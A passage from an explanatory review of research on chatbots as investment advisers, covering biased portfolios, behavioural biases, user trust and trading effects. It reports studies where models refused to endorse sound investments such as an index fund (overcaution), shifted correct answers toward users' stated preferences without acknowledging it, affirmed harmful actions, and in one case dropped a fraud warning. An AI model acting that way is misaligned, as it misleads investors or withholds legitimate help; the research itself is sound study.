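Choukhmane and colleagues also reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time. Messages by women led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than messages by men. Messages by people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to $46,000 (4.1%) less than messages by people who got them all right. In both comparisons, GPT-5.2 had recommended a lower share of stocks to the group that ended up with less. The largest gap, $100,000 or 5.7%, was between people who had used AI for financial advice in the past three months and those who hadn't, whom GPT-5.2 advised to save less.

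To find out how much of the gender gap came from the model, the researchers took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman." For the same label, a woman's message lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.96 percentage points in a single year. For the same message, the female label lowered it by another 0.54 points. So about two-thirds of the gap came from what people wrote, and one-third from the model's response to the label. Adding labels for race made no clear difference.

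Less wealth at 60 doesn't necessarily leave someone worse off. Stocks have higher average returns partly because they are riskier, and GPT-5.2 was already recommending more saving than life-cycle theory prescribes. The people it told to save less may have received the better plan. But two people in the same financial position could get different plans because one of them knew which words to use, and that is harder to defend.

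Leaving out personal details can also bias the advice. *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, by Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues, compared how 1,272 people and 1,350 AI-generated personas rated stocks, bonds and cash. By default, the AI ratings leaned toward the preferences of young, high-income people. This bias disappeared when the prompt stated the person's demographics. An older or poorer user who gives few details may therefore get advice better suited to someone younger or richer.

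### Concentrated portfolios and popular stocks

Older models gave worse investment advice when users asked for specific products. For *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) sent 270 requests to ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. They posed as investors aged 15, 30 or 50 with $10,000 and low, medium or high risk tolerance, and asked for a table of investments with ticker symbols and amounts. They then compared the answers with a Vanguard global stock index fund.

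US companies made up more than 93% of the shares the chatbots recommended, compared with 59% of those in the Vanguard fund. The chatbots put more than 51% of the money into individual stocks or actively managed funds, whose managers choose investments to try to beat the market. Up to 28% went into the three stocks that people had traded most in the previous three months, compared with 9% for the fund. Fees were also higher. The chatbots recommended more active investments to people who said they would take a lot of risk, although picking a few stocks adds risk that, in theory, earns no reward.

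Some of this depends on the choice of benchmark. An American who will retire in the United States may have good reason to hold more than 59% in US companies. The most heavily traded stocks are often among the largest, so recommending them is weak evidence of trend chasing. Over the 18 months from July 2023, the portfolios from ChatGPT and Gemini earned risk-adjusted returns that did not differ significantly from the fund's, while Copilot's did worse. Winder and colleagues attribute the better results to a boom in technology stocks, which the chatbots had favored.

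They also tested whether users could get better advice by changing their prompts. Adding that the user didn't want to pay management fees had little effect on fees and still left over 48% of the money in individual stocks and active funds. A broader request to avoid poor diversification, concentrated risks and active management cut the active share by more than 32%, and the share in heavily traded stocks no longer differed significantly from the fund's. US companies still made up about 80% of the shares. Users who don't know about these mistakes most need the broader prompt but are the least likely to write it.

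In a smaller check, Winder and colleagues found similar faults in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. By contrast, the lifetime simulation with GPT-5.2 had very little money in individual stocks. Newer models may have improved, but the prompts also differed. The request for ticker symbols invites a list of stocks, while the people surveyed by Choukhmane and colleagues asked for general guidance. The high stock-picking figures may not apply to the models of late 2026. Researchers could settle this by sending the ticker request to current models.

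### Advice that depends on one trait

A chatbot can mention a client's age, income and debts and still base the portfolio on something else. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) call this heuristic collapse. To detect it, they created 1,000 imaginary clients whose traits varied independently, so that older clients, for example, did not tend to be richer. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict the share of the portfolio in each type of asset from the client's traits.

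If the simple model predicts the chatbot's choices well, researchers can use it to see which traits mattered. Ross and Lo calculated each trait's share of the total importance and combined the shares in one score:

Feature concentration = the sum of the squared importance shares

If five traits matter equally, each has a share of 0.2 and the score is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one trait has 88% of the importance and the other four have 3% each, the score is 0.88² + 4 × 0.03² = 0.78. Ross and Lo found the same score for GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, where the simple model explained 88% of the variation. Across most of the language models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for between 57% and 88% of the importance, and income for very little. The full GPT-5.4 model drew on more traits.

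This method doesn't require anyone to know the correct portfolio, which is useful because good advisers disagree about what it is. But a high score is not always a fault. In the basic mean-variance formula that many robo-advisers build on, risk aversion is the only client trait that affects the share in stocks, so an adviser that followed the formula perfectly would get the highest possible score. Relying on one trait is harder to defend under life-cycle theory, where age and future income also matter, and under legal standards that require advisers to consider a client's full circumstances.

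A chatbot that relies on stated risk tolerance also has the same weakness as a robo-adviser's questionnaire. It could recommend more stocks to someone who feels bold only because the market has just had a good year.

Ross and Lo also required the models to search the web before answering. This made GPT-4o's decisions about cash depend on a wider range of traits, but it made its decisions about stocks depend more heavily on a few. After searching, the GPT-5.4 models recommended portfolios that were more diversified but also more alike across clients.

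Newer models still rely heavily on risk tolerance. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. Each model chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for each of the same 1,000 imaginary clients. Risk tolerance and time horizon affected the choices most. Age and marital status also affected all three models' choices, but gender affected only Claude's. The models also differed in how much risk they recommended for identical clients.

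### Beliefs and preferences

Investors can make bad decisions because they misjudge the odds, or because they know the odds but weigh gains and losses inconsistently. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models for both faults using 16 questions that psychologists had developed to study people, ten about beliefs and six about preferences.

One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In one version, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 and $2,000. Most people take the sure amount when the choice is framed as a gain and gamble when it is framed as a loss. This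 pattern is the basis of the prospect-theory explanation for the disposition effect.

Bini and colleagues asked 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each question 100 times. On belief questions, larger and newer models were more rational. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the rational answer to all ten, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. On preference questions, larger and newer models were less rational. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus usually gave the typical human answer to four of the six, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2.

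The researchers suggest, but did not test, that more data and computing power help models estimate probabilities, while training on human feedback makes their choices more like people's. The models' training data may also have included these famous questions, but the belief results were similar in a forecasting task with newly simulated numbers. Larger models made nearly rational short-term forecasts, while smaller ones predicted that recent values would persist for too long, much as people do. Over longer horizons, even the larger models made this mistake.

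Telling the models to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. But adding a four-step procedure for the calculation failed to reduce the bias on three of the preference questions, and adding a summary of human errors that the models should avoid reduced rational answers by about 29%.

The models in this study date from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 generations or earlier. Their mistakes about odds are the least likely to carry over to the models of late 2026, since such mistakes were already shrinking as models improved. Newer models' preferences are harder to predict. The trend toward human-like choices might have continued, or models trained to reason at length might have reversed it.

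### Stated odds and actual choices

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, compared models' stated probabilities with their choices in the same task. The models played a six-round investment game. Each round, they chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. Each game used either a good stock, with a 75% chance of a gain each round, or a bad one, with a 25% chance. After each choice, Zheng revealed how the stock had done and asked the model for the probability that it was the good one.

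This question has an exact answer. A gain is three times as likely with a good stock as with a bad one, so each gain triples the odds that the stock is good and each loss divides them by three. After *n* rounds with *k* gains, Bayes' rule gives:

Probability that the stock is good = 1 ÷ (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

After three gains and one loss, the probability *p* that the stock is good is 1 ÷ (1 + 3⁻²) = 90%. The stock's expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which at 90% is $4, more than the bond's $3. The two payoffs are equal when *p* is 80%, and below that the bond pays more on average.

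Before each choice, Zheng showed the models a picture and asked what past events or memories it brought to mind. The pictures ranged from happy scenes, such as a successful marriage proposal, to unhappy ones, such as a team losing a match. The instructions stated that the picture was unrelated to the investment, but the models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones. The pictures hardly changed the probabilities the models stated, which stayed close to the Bayesian answer.

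The models also took too much risk overall. Given the odds in the game, someone trying to earn the most money on average would choose the stock in about 21% of rounds, but the models chose it in 46%. Zheng calculated that they would have earned significantly more if they had acted on the probabilities they stated.

The order of the questions mattered. When Zheng asked for the probability right after the picture, the pictures also affected the stated probabilities. A model's odds may therefore be accurate in one part of a conversation but not in another.

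The main experiment used eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and the effect was weaker in the GPT-5.4 versions. The 16.8-point figure is probably too high for the models of late 2026. A small effect could still matter if many people use the same chatbot and a feature of its design, such as a cheerful picture, pushes them all toward riskier investments at once.

### Testing an adviser

Zheng's results are a problem for anyone who tests a chatbot by asking it questions about finance, because a model could get every question about the odds right and still recommend the wrong investment. A better test would check whether the portfolio or trade the model recommends fits the probabilities it gives. The tester should also include the kind of irrelevant details real users provide, change the order of the questions and repeat each one several times.

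Tests of a chatbot's advice should also use prompts worded by ordinary users. GPT-5.2's withdrawal recommendations followed the 4% rule in fewer than 9% of cases with the academic prompt, compared with 98% with messages from the public. A firm that tested its chatbot only with its own experts' prompts would have almost entirely missed this overreliance on the rule.

Even a test with realistic questions is incomplete if it ends after one answer. The lifetime simulation treated each year's message as a new conversation, but real users can ask follow-up questions or argue with advice they don't like. Models tend to shift toward a user's stated opinion, so a model may give sensible advice at first and then change it when the user disagrees.

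## Whether chatbots challenge or confirm an investor's beliefs

A chatbot can strengthen an investor's bias even if nobody profits from it. Suppose someone owns a stock that has fallen 40% and asks only why it will recover. A chatbot that accepts that premise will give several reasons to hold the stock, and the investor may become more certain of a recovery, even if every reason is true.

The user causes part of this problem by asking a one-sided question and possibly accepting the answer without checking it. The model can make the problem worse through sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer toward what the user appears to believe or want.

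How much an investor should learn from a chatbot's agreement depends on whether the chatbot would have disagreed if the investor were wrong. Say an investor thinks a stock has a 60% chance of beating the market, and believes the chatbot gets such questions right 80% of the time. If the chatbot reaches its view independently and agrees, Bayes' rule raises the 60% to (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 86%. If it would have agreed either way, the investor should stay at 60%. An investor who mistakes the second case for the first will become overconfident.

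### One-sided questions

People tend to search in words that fit what they already believe, and search tools tend to answer only what people ask. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that this combination limits how much people change their minds. They ran 21 studies on topics that included health and finance, using Google, ChatGPT and tools they built themselves. Prompting users to correct for their narrow searches did little. Changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader results worked better, which suggests that the fix has to come from the tool's builders.

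In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested how using a chatbot affects investment decisions. According to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, 374 participants first chose among an ordinary exchange-traded fund, a matching fund that followed environmental, social and governance criteria, and risk-free cash, knowing only the investments' names. The researchers then randomly assigned them a keyword search engine, a chatbot or no extra source of information, and had them revisit their choice. The chatbot was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but participants weren't shown its name. Those who picked cash kept their stake, while the stakes of those who picked a fund rose or fell with it.

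People with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested than people in the other two groups. They also seemed to find investing less difficult and feel more confident in their choices. This could be a large benefit for someone who would otherwise keep all their savings in cash.

But the chatbot also helped people confirm beliefs that the researchers had induced in them. Inducing the beliefs ensured that they didn't rest on real knowledge. An investor's existing opinion may, so a chatbot that strengthens it could be doing the right thing. Damm and colleagues conclude that users can get even an unbiased chatbot to validate what they want to believe. Making models less sycophantic would therefore solve only part of the problem.

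### Agreement and optimism in the replies

Models tend to side with their users in many settings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or harm (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). Most of these actions concerned personal matters, though. A reply can also mislead an investor by being too optimistic about stocks in general.

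In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026) tried to separate agreement from optimism. They took posts about individual stocks from r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum popular with retail traders, and had a language model reply to each one. They scored each reply by asking a model how likely the stock was to rise, first given only the post and then given both the post and the reply. The average human reply lowered the estimated probability by about 23 percentage points, while the average AI reply raised it by about 3.

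The AI's replies to pessimistic posts were also more optimistic than the human ones. If the AI had simply agreed with users more than people did, those replies would have been more pessimistic. Balasubramaniam and colleagues explain this with a model in which each reply mixes the user's view with a bullish default, an expectation that prices will rise. In a simplified version, suppose the default is a 70% chance of a rise and both views get equal weight. A poster who puts the chance at 30% gets a reply at 50%, which is closer to the poster's view than the default is, but still more bullish than the poster.

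Some of the optimism came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the assistant that wrote the replies, was consistently more bullish than the same model before that training. Telling it to answer as a professional investor closed only about 14% of the gap with the human replies.

Mistral-7B-Instruct is a small, early model, so the gap may be a different size in the assistants of late 2026. Most of the gap arose because the human commenters were much more negative than the original post, while the AI's sentiment roughly matched it. Commenters on that forum may be unusually skeptical. Still, an investor who used to post there and now asks a chatbot could lose a lot of useful criticism. And if a chatbot is bullish by default, it is poorly suited to persuade someone that a losing stock won't recover.

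### Disputed answers and stated preferences

Sycophancy is easiest to measure when a question has one correct answer. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Writer, used two sets of questions about companies' financial filings. In FinanceBench, the model answered from material in its prompt. In the harder Finance Agent test, it had to find the evidence itself with software tools and often do calculations.

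The researchers put pressure on the models in different ways. In one version, the user said the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked the model to try again. In another, the user also proposed a specific wrong answer. In the last, nobody disputed anything. Instead, the researchers added a description of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behavior, written to point away from the correct answer. These are some of the accuracy rates on FinanceBench:

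| Model | No pressure | User disputes the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | Preferences in the prompt | Preferences in the prompt, with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 76% | 27% | 60% |

The preferences lowered accuracy much more than open disagreement did. Extra text alone can't explain the drop, because accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% when the researchers added neutral material instead.

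Zhao and colleagues describe the losses from disputes as low to modest, which fits OpenAI's models but not all the others. On the Finance Agent test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 62% to 36% when a user proposed a wrong answer, and Kimi K2 Thinking's fell from 50% to 22%. The averages can also hide cases where a model abandons a correct answer, because a user who disputes every answer also prompts the model to fix some mistakes, which offsets the losses. Such corrections may explain why GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 87% to 91%.

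A chatbot that remembers past conversations may pick up a user's preferences without the user repeating them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on FinanceBench when the preferences came from a memory tool instead of the prompt, scoring 79% and 73%, but Gemini 3 Pro still fell to 39%. With the preferences in the prompt, 76% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers and 58% of Claude Opus 4.5's did not acknowledge any influence from the preferences. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, but a user could not have told which.

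The best remedy was a second language model that removed biased preferences before they reached the main model. It recovered only part of the lost accuracy, as the last column of the table shows. Labeling the added information with a reliability score helped some models moderately. Training a model on examples that contained misleading preferences did not make it robust.

The filter would be harder to use in real investment advice. A user's preferences don't affect what a company earned last year, so removing them from a question about earnings does no harm. But a portfolio should depend on how much risk the client can tolerate, and a filter that removed this information would make the advice worse. The filter would have to keep "I need this money in two years" and remove "I know this stock will recover," even when both appear in the same message.

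### Fraud warnings under pressure

Most models did much better in a fraud test. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested seven models on 12 investments, six of which were fraudulent or too suspicious to recommend. Some of these six promised impossible returns, such as 40% a year with no volatility. Others had a structure typical of fraud, or results that were suspicious only when considered together. In half of the 3,360 conversations, the user asked for an honest assessment, and in the other half the user was already enthusiastic. In both halves, the user then kept pressing, for example by citing their own research or saying that other people had invested.

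A separate model rated the warning in each answer from 0 (no warning) to 5 (an unmistakable fraud warning). For the six bad investments, the first answers averaged 4.57 when users were neutral and 4.64 when they were enthusiastic, so enthusiasm did not weaken the warnings. No model endorsed any of the six in its first answer, and in later turns models switched to an endorsement in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

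Powdthavee also asked 1,201 American adults to act as advisers. Before any pressure, they endorsed the bad investments 13% to 14% of the time. After the user pushed back, 16% to 26% of those who had given a warning reported dropping it, depending on the type of fraud and the user's opening message. The rate for the models was 0% to 8%. The participants were paid volunteers, not professionals, and more than a quarter of those who reached this stage wrote replies with no usable advice. Ratings of the usable replies gave lower human rates, at 4% to 12% when the user had started out enthusiastic.

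The models were also too cautious. They endorsed the three sound investments, including an S&P 500 index fund, in only 44% of first answers, compared with 78% for people. This caution could discourage someone from making a good investment.

Some models also weakened their warnings without endorsing the investment. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points after the user's first reply, and in one case it dropped the warning completely and gave the user a checklist for going ahead. Warnings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grew slightly stronger. In another check, instructions to maximize user satisfaction lowered the average strength of the warnings by 0.44 points but didn't eliminate it. A company can therefore soften a chatbot's warnings without telling it to hide anything.

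Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its accuracy on Finance Agent fell by 26 percentage points after a user proposed a wrong answer. The same model resisted users in the other study, so the results depend at least partly on the task.

One likely reason is that models have been trained on descriptions of investment scams, so they can recognize a guaranteed 40% return as suspicious. Powdthavee suggests that training against harmful answers may also override the tendency to please users. Neither protection applies to a figure calculated from a company's filing, where it is plausible that the model made an arithmetic mistake. The users also applied different kinds of pressure. Enthusiasm is not evidence that a fund is real, but a proposed figure looks like a correction. Finally, a weaker fraud warning still counts as a warning, while a figure is either right or wrong.

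Most trading errors fall somewhere between these tests. Holding a losing stock or putting half one's savings in one company is legal and sometimes turns out well, so it is less likely to trigger a model's fraud warnings. The model also has no single figure to check. The fraud results are good evidence that chatbots can protect people from obvious scams, but much weaker evidence that they will challenge an ordinary bad trade.

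### Whether sycophancy outweighs good advice

A sycophantic adviser can still improve decisions if it also tells people something useful. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reports an experiment on chatbot advice with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The chatbot flattered users and gave more reasons for the choice they already favored. Even so, its advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, although most experts in an accompanying survey had predicted the opposite. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect.

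These results support the view that sycophancy makes advice less useful but not necessarily harmful. But they are averages over many kinds of decisions, and an investor who has already lost money on a stock may care more about being right than a participant in an experiment does.

There is also some evidence that chatbots do more than echo investors and bring up options they didn't ask about. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied conversations on a US wealth-management platform and raised the possibility that sycophantic answers would leave people's investments unchanged. Gupta (2026), who supervised the research, reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* that investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their prompts, while the AI recommended buying one in 18% of its answers.

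People may still prefer the chatbot that agrees. Schwardmann found that participants did not want more sycophancy, but another 2026 experiment, by Hall and Hart, suggests otherwise. In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), Lee describes how 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer answers and felt they had learned more. The popular model had much the same effect as the validating one. The two studies may disagree because people probably want more reassurance about a relationship than about an economic choice. It isn't clear whether an investor with a large loss is more like someone with a relationship problem or someone making an economic choice.

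### Following wrong answers

A user may also adopt a chatbot's mistake without having wanted to believe it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They ran three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, using puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

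In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles. Some worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. Those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%.

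People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. If these rates stayed the same, a chatbot would help on average if it was right on only slightly more than 36% of the puzzles, since (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36. Deferring to an adviser that is usually right can therefore be sensible, but people did much worse with the chatbot than they would have done alone on the questions it got wrong.

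Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who saw more of its wrong answers.

The pattern persisted in the second experiment among people who had 30 seconds for each puzzle. For those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. Accuracy was 33% under the same time limit without the chatbot.

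In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards and feedback helped people reject the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and immediately learned whether they were right, rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

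Investors have more money at stake than these participants, which should make them more careful. But their feedback is much worse, because market noise can hide for years whether an answer was right. The participants could also check the answers to the puzzles with a little effort, while investors have no such way to check a stock's future price.

People can follow advice without learning much from it. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The advice, usually to cut spending, changed how people's inflation expectations affected their plans and actual spending. Their uncertainty and their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

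### Confidence in one's own ability

An investor who gets an answer from a chatbot may believe they could have worked it out alone. This belief is different from confidence in the answer, and it can lead to bad trades long after the conversation ends. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, tested whether chatbots encourage it. Participants read two companies' earnings announcements and answered questions about them. Some typed questions to a fictional tool called FinGPT, which wrote its replies one word at a time. Others saw the same questions and replies on a static page, and a third group had no tool.

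Afterward, everyone rated how well they could answer such questions without outside help. People who had typed questions to FinGPT rated themselves higher than either of the other groups did, but they did worse on a quiz than those who had read the same information from FinGPT on a static page. Reading the static page did not significantly raise people's ratings, so the likely cause was the back-and-forth. Croom argues that people who feel in control of a tool credit themselves with what it did.

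In a second experiment, all participants typed questions, and Croom varied how conversational the tool was. The more conversational version again raised people's view of their ability. In a third experiment, the effect appeared when the task was complex but not when it was simple. People with a higher view of their ability were also more willing to invest. Investors are most likely to need help with complex tasks, so the effect may be strongest where chatbots are most useful.

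Croom's results suggest that AI itself may account for some of the extra confidence that YouGov found among do-it-yourself investors who used it. Greater willingness to invest could help someone who holds only cash and would buy a broad fund, but it could hurt someone who already trades individual stocks too often.

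## How investors trade when they use chatbots

Experiments can show that a chatbot makes people more confident or more willing to invest, but not what they then do with their own savings. That is hard to find out because AI companies hold the records of conversations and brokers hold the records of trades. Most researchers have had data on only one side, either the questions investors ask or market-wide prices and trading volume.

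### What investors ask

In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.7 million stock-related queries sent to one of China's largest generative AI platforms in the first half of 2024 and compared them with market data on the same stocks. They did not have access to users' brokerage accounts.

HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* sorts users' chatbot queries into overlapping groups. In 77.6% of queries, users wanted the AI to connect or interpret information, for example to explain why something had happened or how two companies compared. In 44.5% they wanted it to find information, in 38.8% they asked broader questions, such as which stocks to watch, and in only 3.3% they asked for a summary. According to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*,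 40% of users asked only one question about stocks, and 8.5% asked more than 20.

Queries rose when companies made announcements, but the increase mostly tracked media coverage. Investors seem to hear about a stock in the news and then ask the AI what the news means. A chatbot used this way can explain a stock well, but it does little to reduce attention-driven buying, because investors have already picked the stock from the headlines.

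Users were more likely to keep using the platform after short answers that had correctly signaled whether a stock would rise or fall. This is a poor way to choose an adviser, since a few correct signals may be luck. Users also showed some signs of learning. When early answers mentioned a measure such as return on equity (a company's profit relative to its shareholders' money), users were more likely to ask about it later.

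Ecker and colleagues also found that stocks with more queries had more informed trading, meaning trading by people who know something the price doesn't yet reflect. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from how prices respond to orders. The same stocks had wider bid-ask spreads, meaning a larger gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller accepts. Dealers tend to widen the spread when they fear that the people they trade with know more than they do. But the AI's users may not have been the informed traders, because a big piece of news could bring professionals into a stock and send amateurs to a chatbot on the same day.

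The researchers write in the HEC Paris article that they can't say whether users become better investors or whether AI improves their trading performance.

### What happens when ChatGPT fails

ChatGPT sometimes stops working during trading hours. If investors rely on it, they should trade less during these outages, and researchers can estimate how much less by comparing trading during an outage with trading at the same time of day on other days. The comparison works because outages usually have causes unrelated to the stock market, such as a software bug or a power failure at a data center.

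Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied trading during eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, using market-wide prices and volume rather than data from individual accounts. Their university has published two figures for the fall in trading volume, about 10% in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Chong reports that volume fell only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that people used ChatGPT for research and not to place orders. The fall was larger for companies with news that day.

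A fall in total volume doesn't show who traded less. Suppose retail investors account for 20% of volume. A 6% fall in the total could mean that they cut their trading by 30% while institutions traded as much as before, or that institutions cut theirs by 7.5% while retail trading stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues found a larger effect in companies where short-term institutional investors owned more of the shares, which suggests that professionals traded less. But ownership doesn't show who traded, and individuals who trade often may favor the same stocks.

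In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) identified retail trades by their prices. US brokers often have customers' orders filled off-exchange, at a fraction of a cent better than the best public price, so an off-exchange purchase at $19.998 probably came from a retail investor. The method misses retail trades at whole cents. It also classifies trades without identifying who made them, so Xiaoxue He had no account data either.

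Across 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades by 6.3%, compared with the same five-minute slots on the previous five trading days. The standard error for the fall in volume implies a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 1% to about 10%. Leaving out days with company news made almost no difference, and there was no significant fall on the day before each outage.

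Even a 5.6% fall in retail trading during an outage is large, given how few investors use AI regularly. In the 2024 survey by Blankespoor and colleagues, about 15% of investors used generative AI for investing every week. If they also made 15% of retail trades, they would have had to cut their trading by 37% to produce that fall. AI users may trade much more than other investors, or the true effect may be nearer the bottom of the range.

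The missing trades also may not have been good ones. The households that traded most earned the least in Barber and Odean's data, so an outage that stopped some trades could have saved people money. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) gives slightly more specific evidence, on the direction of trades. Retail trading began to follow the sentiment that AI found in companies' earnings calls almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped following it during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had been following this kind of signal for years. This suggests ChatGPT gave ordinary investors a signal that professionals already had, but the research compares groups of traders and can't show whether any individual did better.

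These outages happened at least two years ago, and chatbot use has grown since. *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025), a survey by the broker eToro, found that 30% of US retail investors used AI tools to choose or change their investments, up 75% in a year. An outage today could have a larger effect, but people can also switch to another chatbot more easily, so studying outages may reveal less than it used to.

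### Herding through a shared model

Investors herd when many of them trade the same way at the same time, usually because they copy each other or react to the same news. Investors who use chatbots could herd without knowing what anyone else is doing, if they all get similar answers from one model.

Shared errors matter more than independent ones because they don't cancel out. If *n* investors misjudge a stock's value, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

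Variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

If 10,000 investors estimate a stock's value with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10%, their average error has a standard deviation of only 0.1%. If a chatbot halves the standard deviation of each investor's error to 5% but introduces a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the standard deviation of the average error rises to about 1.6%. Each investor then values the stock more accurately, but together they push its price much further from its value.

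Xiaoxue He found signs that retail investors herd more when ChatGPT is available. When it was working, the strongest common pattern in the returns of stocks in the same industry explained 20.8% of their movement, compared with 14.1% during outages. Retail investors also seemed to disagree more during outages, judging by unexplained trading volume. But the most direct measure of herding, how far retail orders leaned toward buying or selling, did not change significantly. By contrast, University at Buffalo School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes research in which order imbalances increased after ChatGPT's release, particularly among retail investors.

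It is also unclear whether the shared trades were good ones. In normal periods, prices fell slightly in the minutes after heavy retail selling and then recovered over three to five days, so sellers tended to sell too low. This pattern weakened during outages, and Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT encourages overreaction. The evidence is thin, since most of the differences are significant only at the 10% level. For purchases, one estimate in the conference slides suggests that ChatGPT helped investors, because the stocks they bought during outages did worse over the next three days. That result could be chance, since it is for one of seven time horizons.

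ChatGPT may weaken the disposition effect by making investors less eager to sell winners. During ChatGPT outages, retail investors sold more heavily after a stock had risen overnight. But a stock that rose overnight can still be far below what its owner paid, so without purchase prices nobody can tell whether these investors were selling winners.

The effects on the whole market are harder to believe. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages, a very large change to attribute to a 5.6% fall in retail trading. All stocks share the same market-wide moves, so millions of observations on individual stocks add little evidence about market-wide volatility. A few calm afternoons among the 21 outages could account for much of the difference.

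Cheng and colleagues also found that trades moved prices less and returns varied less during outages, but they interpreted this as a decline in informed trading. They found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. Both accounts could be right at different times. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which wider use of AI first makes the market more efficient by adding information, and then less efficient as users' errors become more correlated. Evidence from a longer interruption favors the view that AI helps markets. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that bid-ask spreads widened when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, whereas Xiaoxue He found that they narrowed during outages.

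### AI-written posts on two forums

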